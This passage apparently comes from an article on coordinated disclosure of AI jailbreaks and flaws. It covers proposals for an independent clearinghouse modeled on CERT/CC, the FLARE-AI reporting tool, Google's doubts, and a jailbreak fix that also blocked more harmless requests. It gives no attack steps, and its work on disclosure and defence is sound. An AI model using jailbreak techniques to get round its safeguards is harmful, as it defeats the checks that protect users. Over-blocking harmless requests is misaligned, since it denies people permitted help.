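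They ask every developer to publish its grading rules, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. In the long run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn all the affected companies at once and publish statistics on how quickly each one responds. They would model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, although it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

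Google doubts that jailbreaks suit this kind of system, because it believes fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique took less than three weeks, which supports their argument, but it covered only one narrow technique and increased the number of harmless requests that were blocked. An embargo of a few months might be too short for a jailbreak that exploits something every model learns. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.
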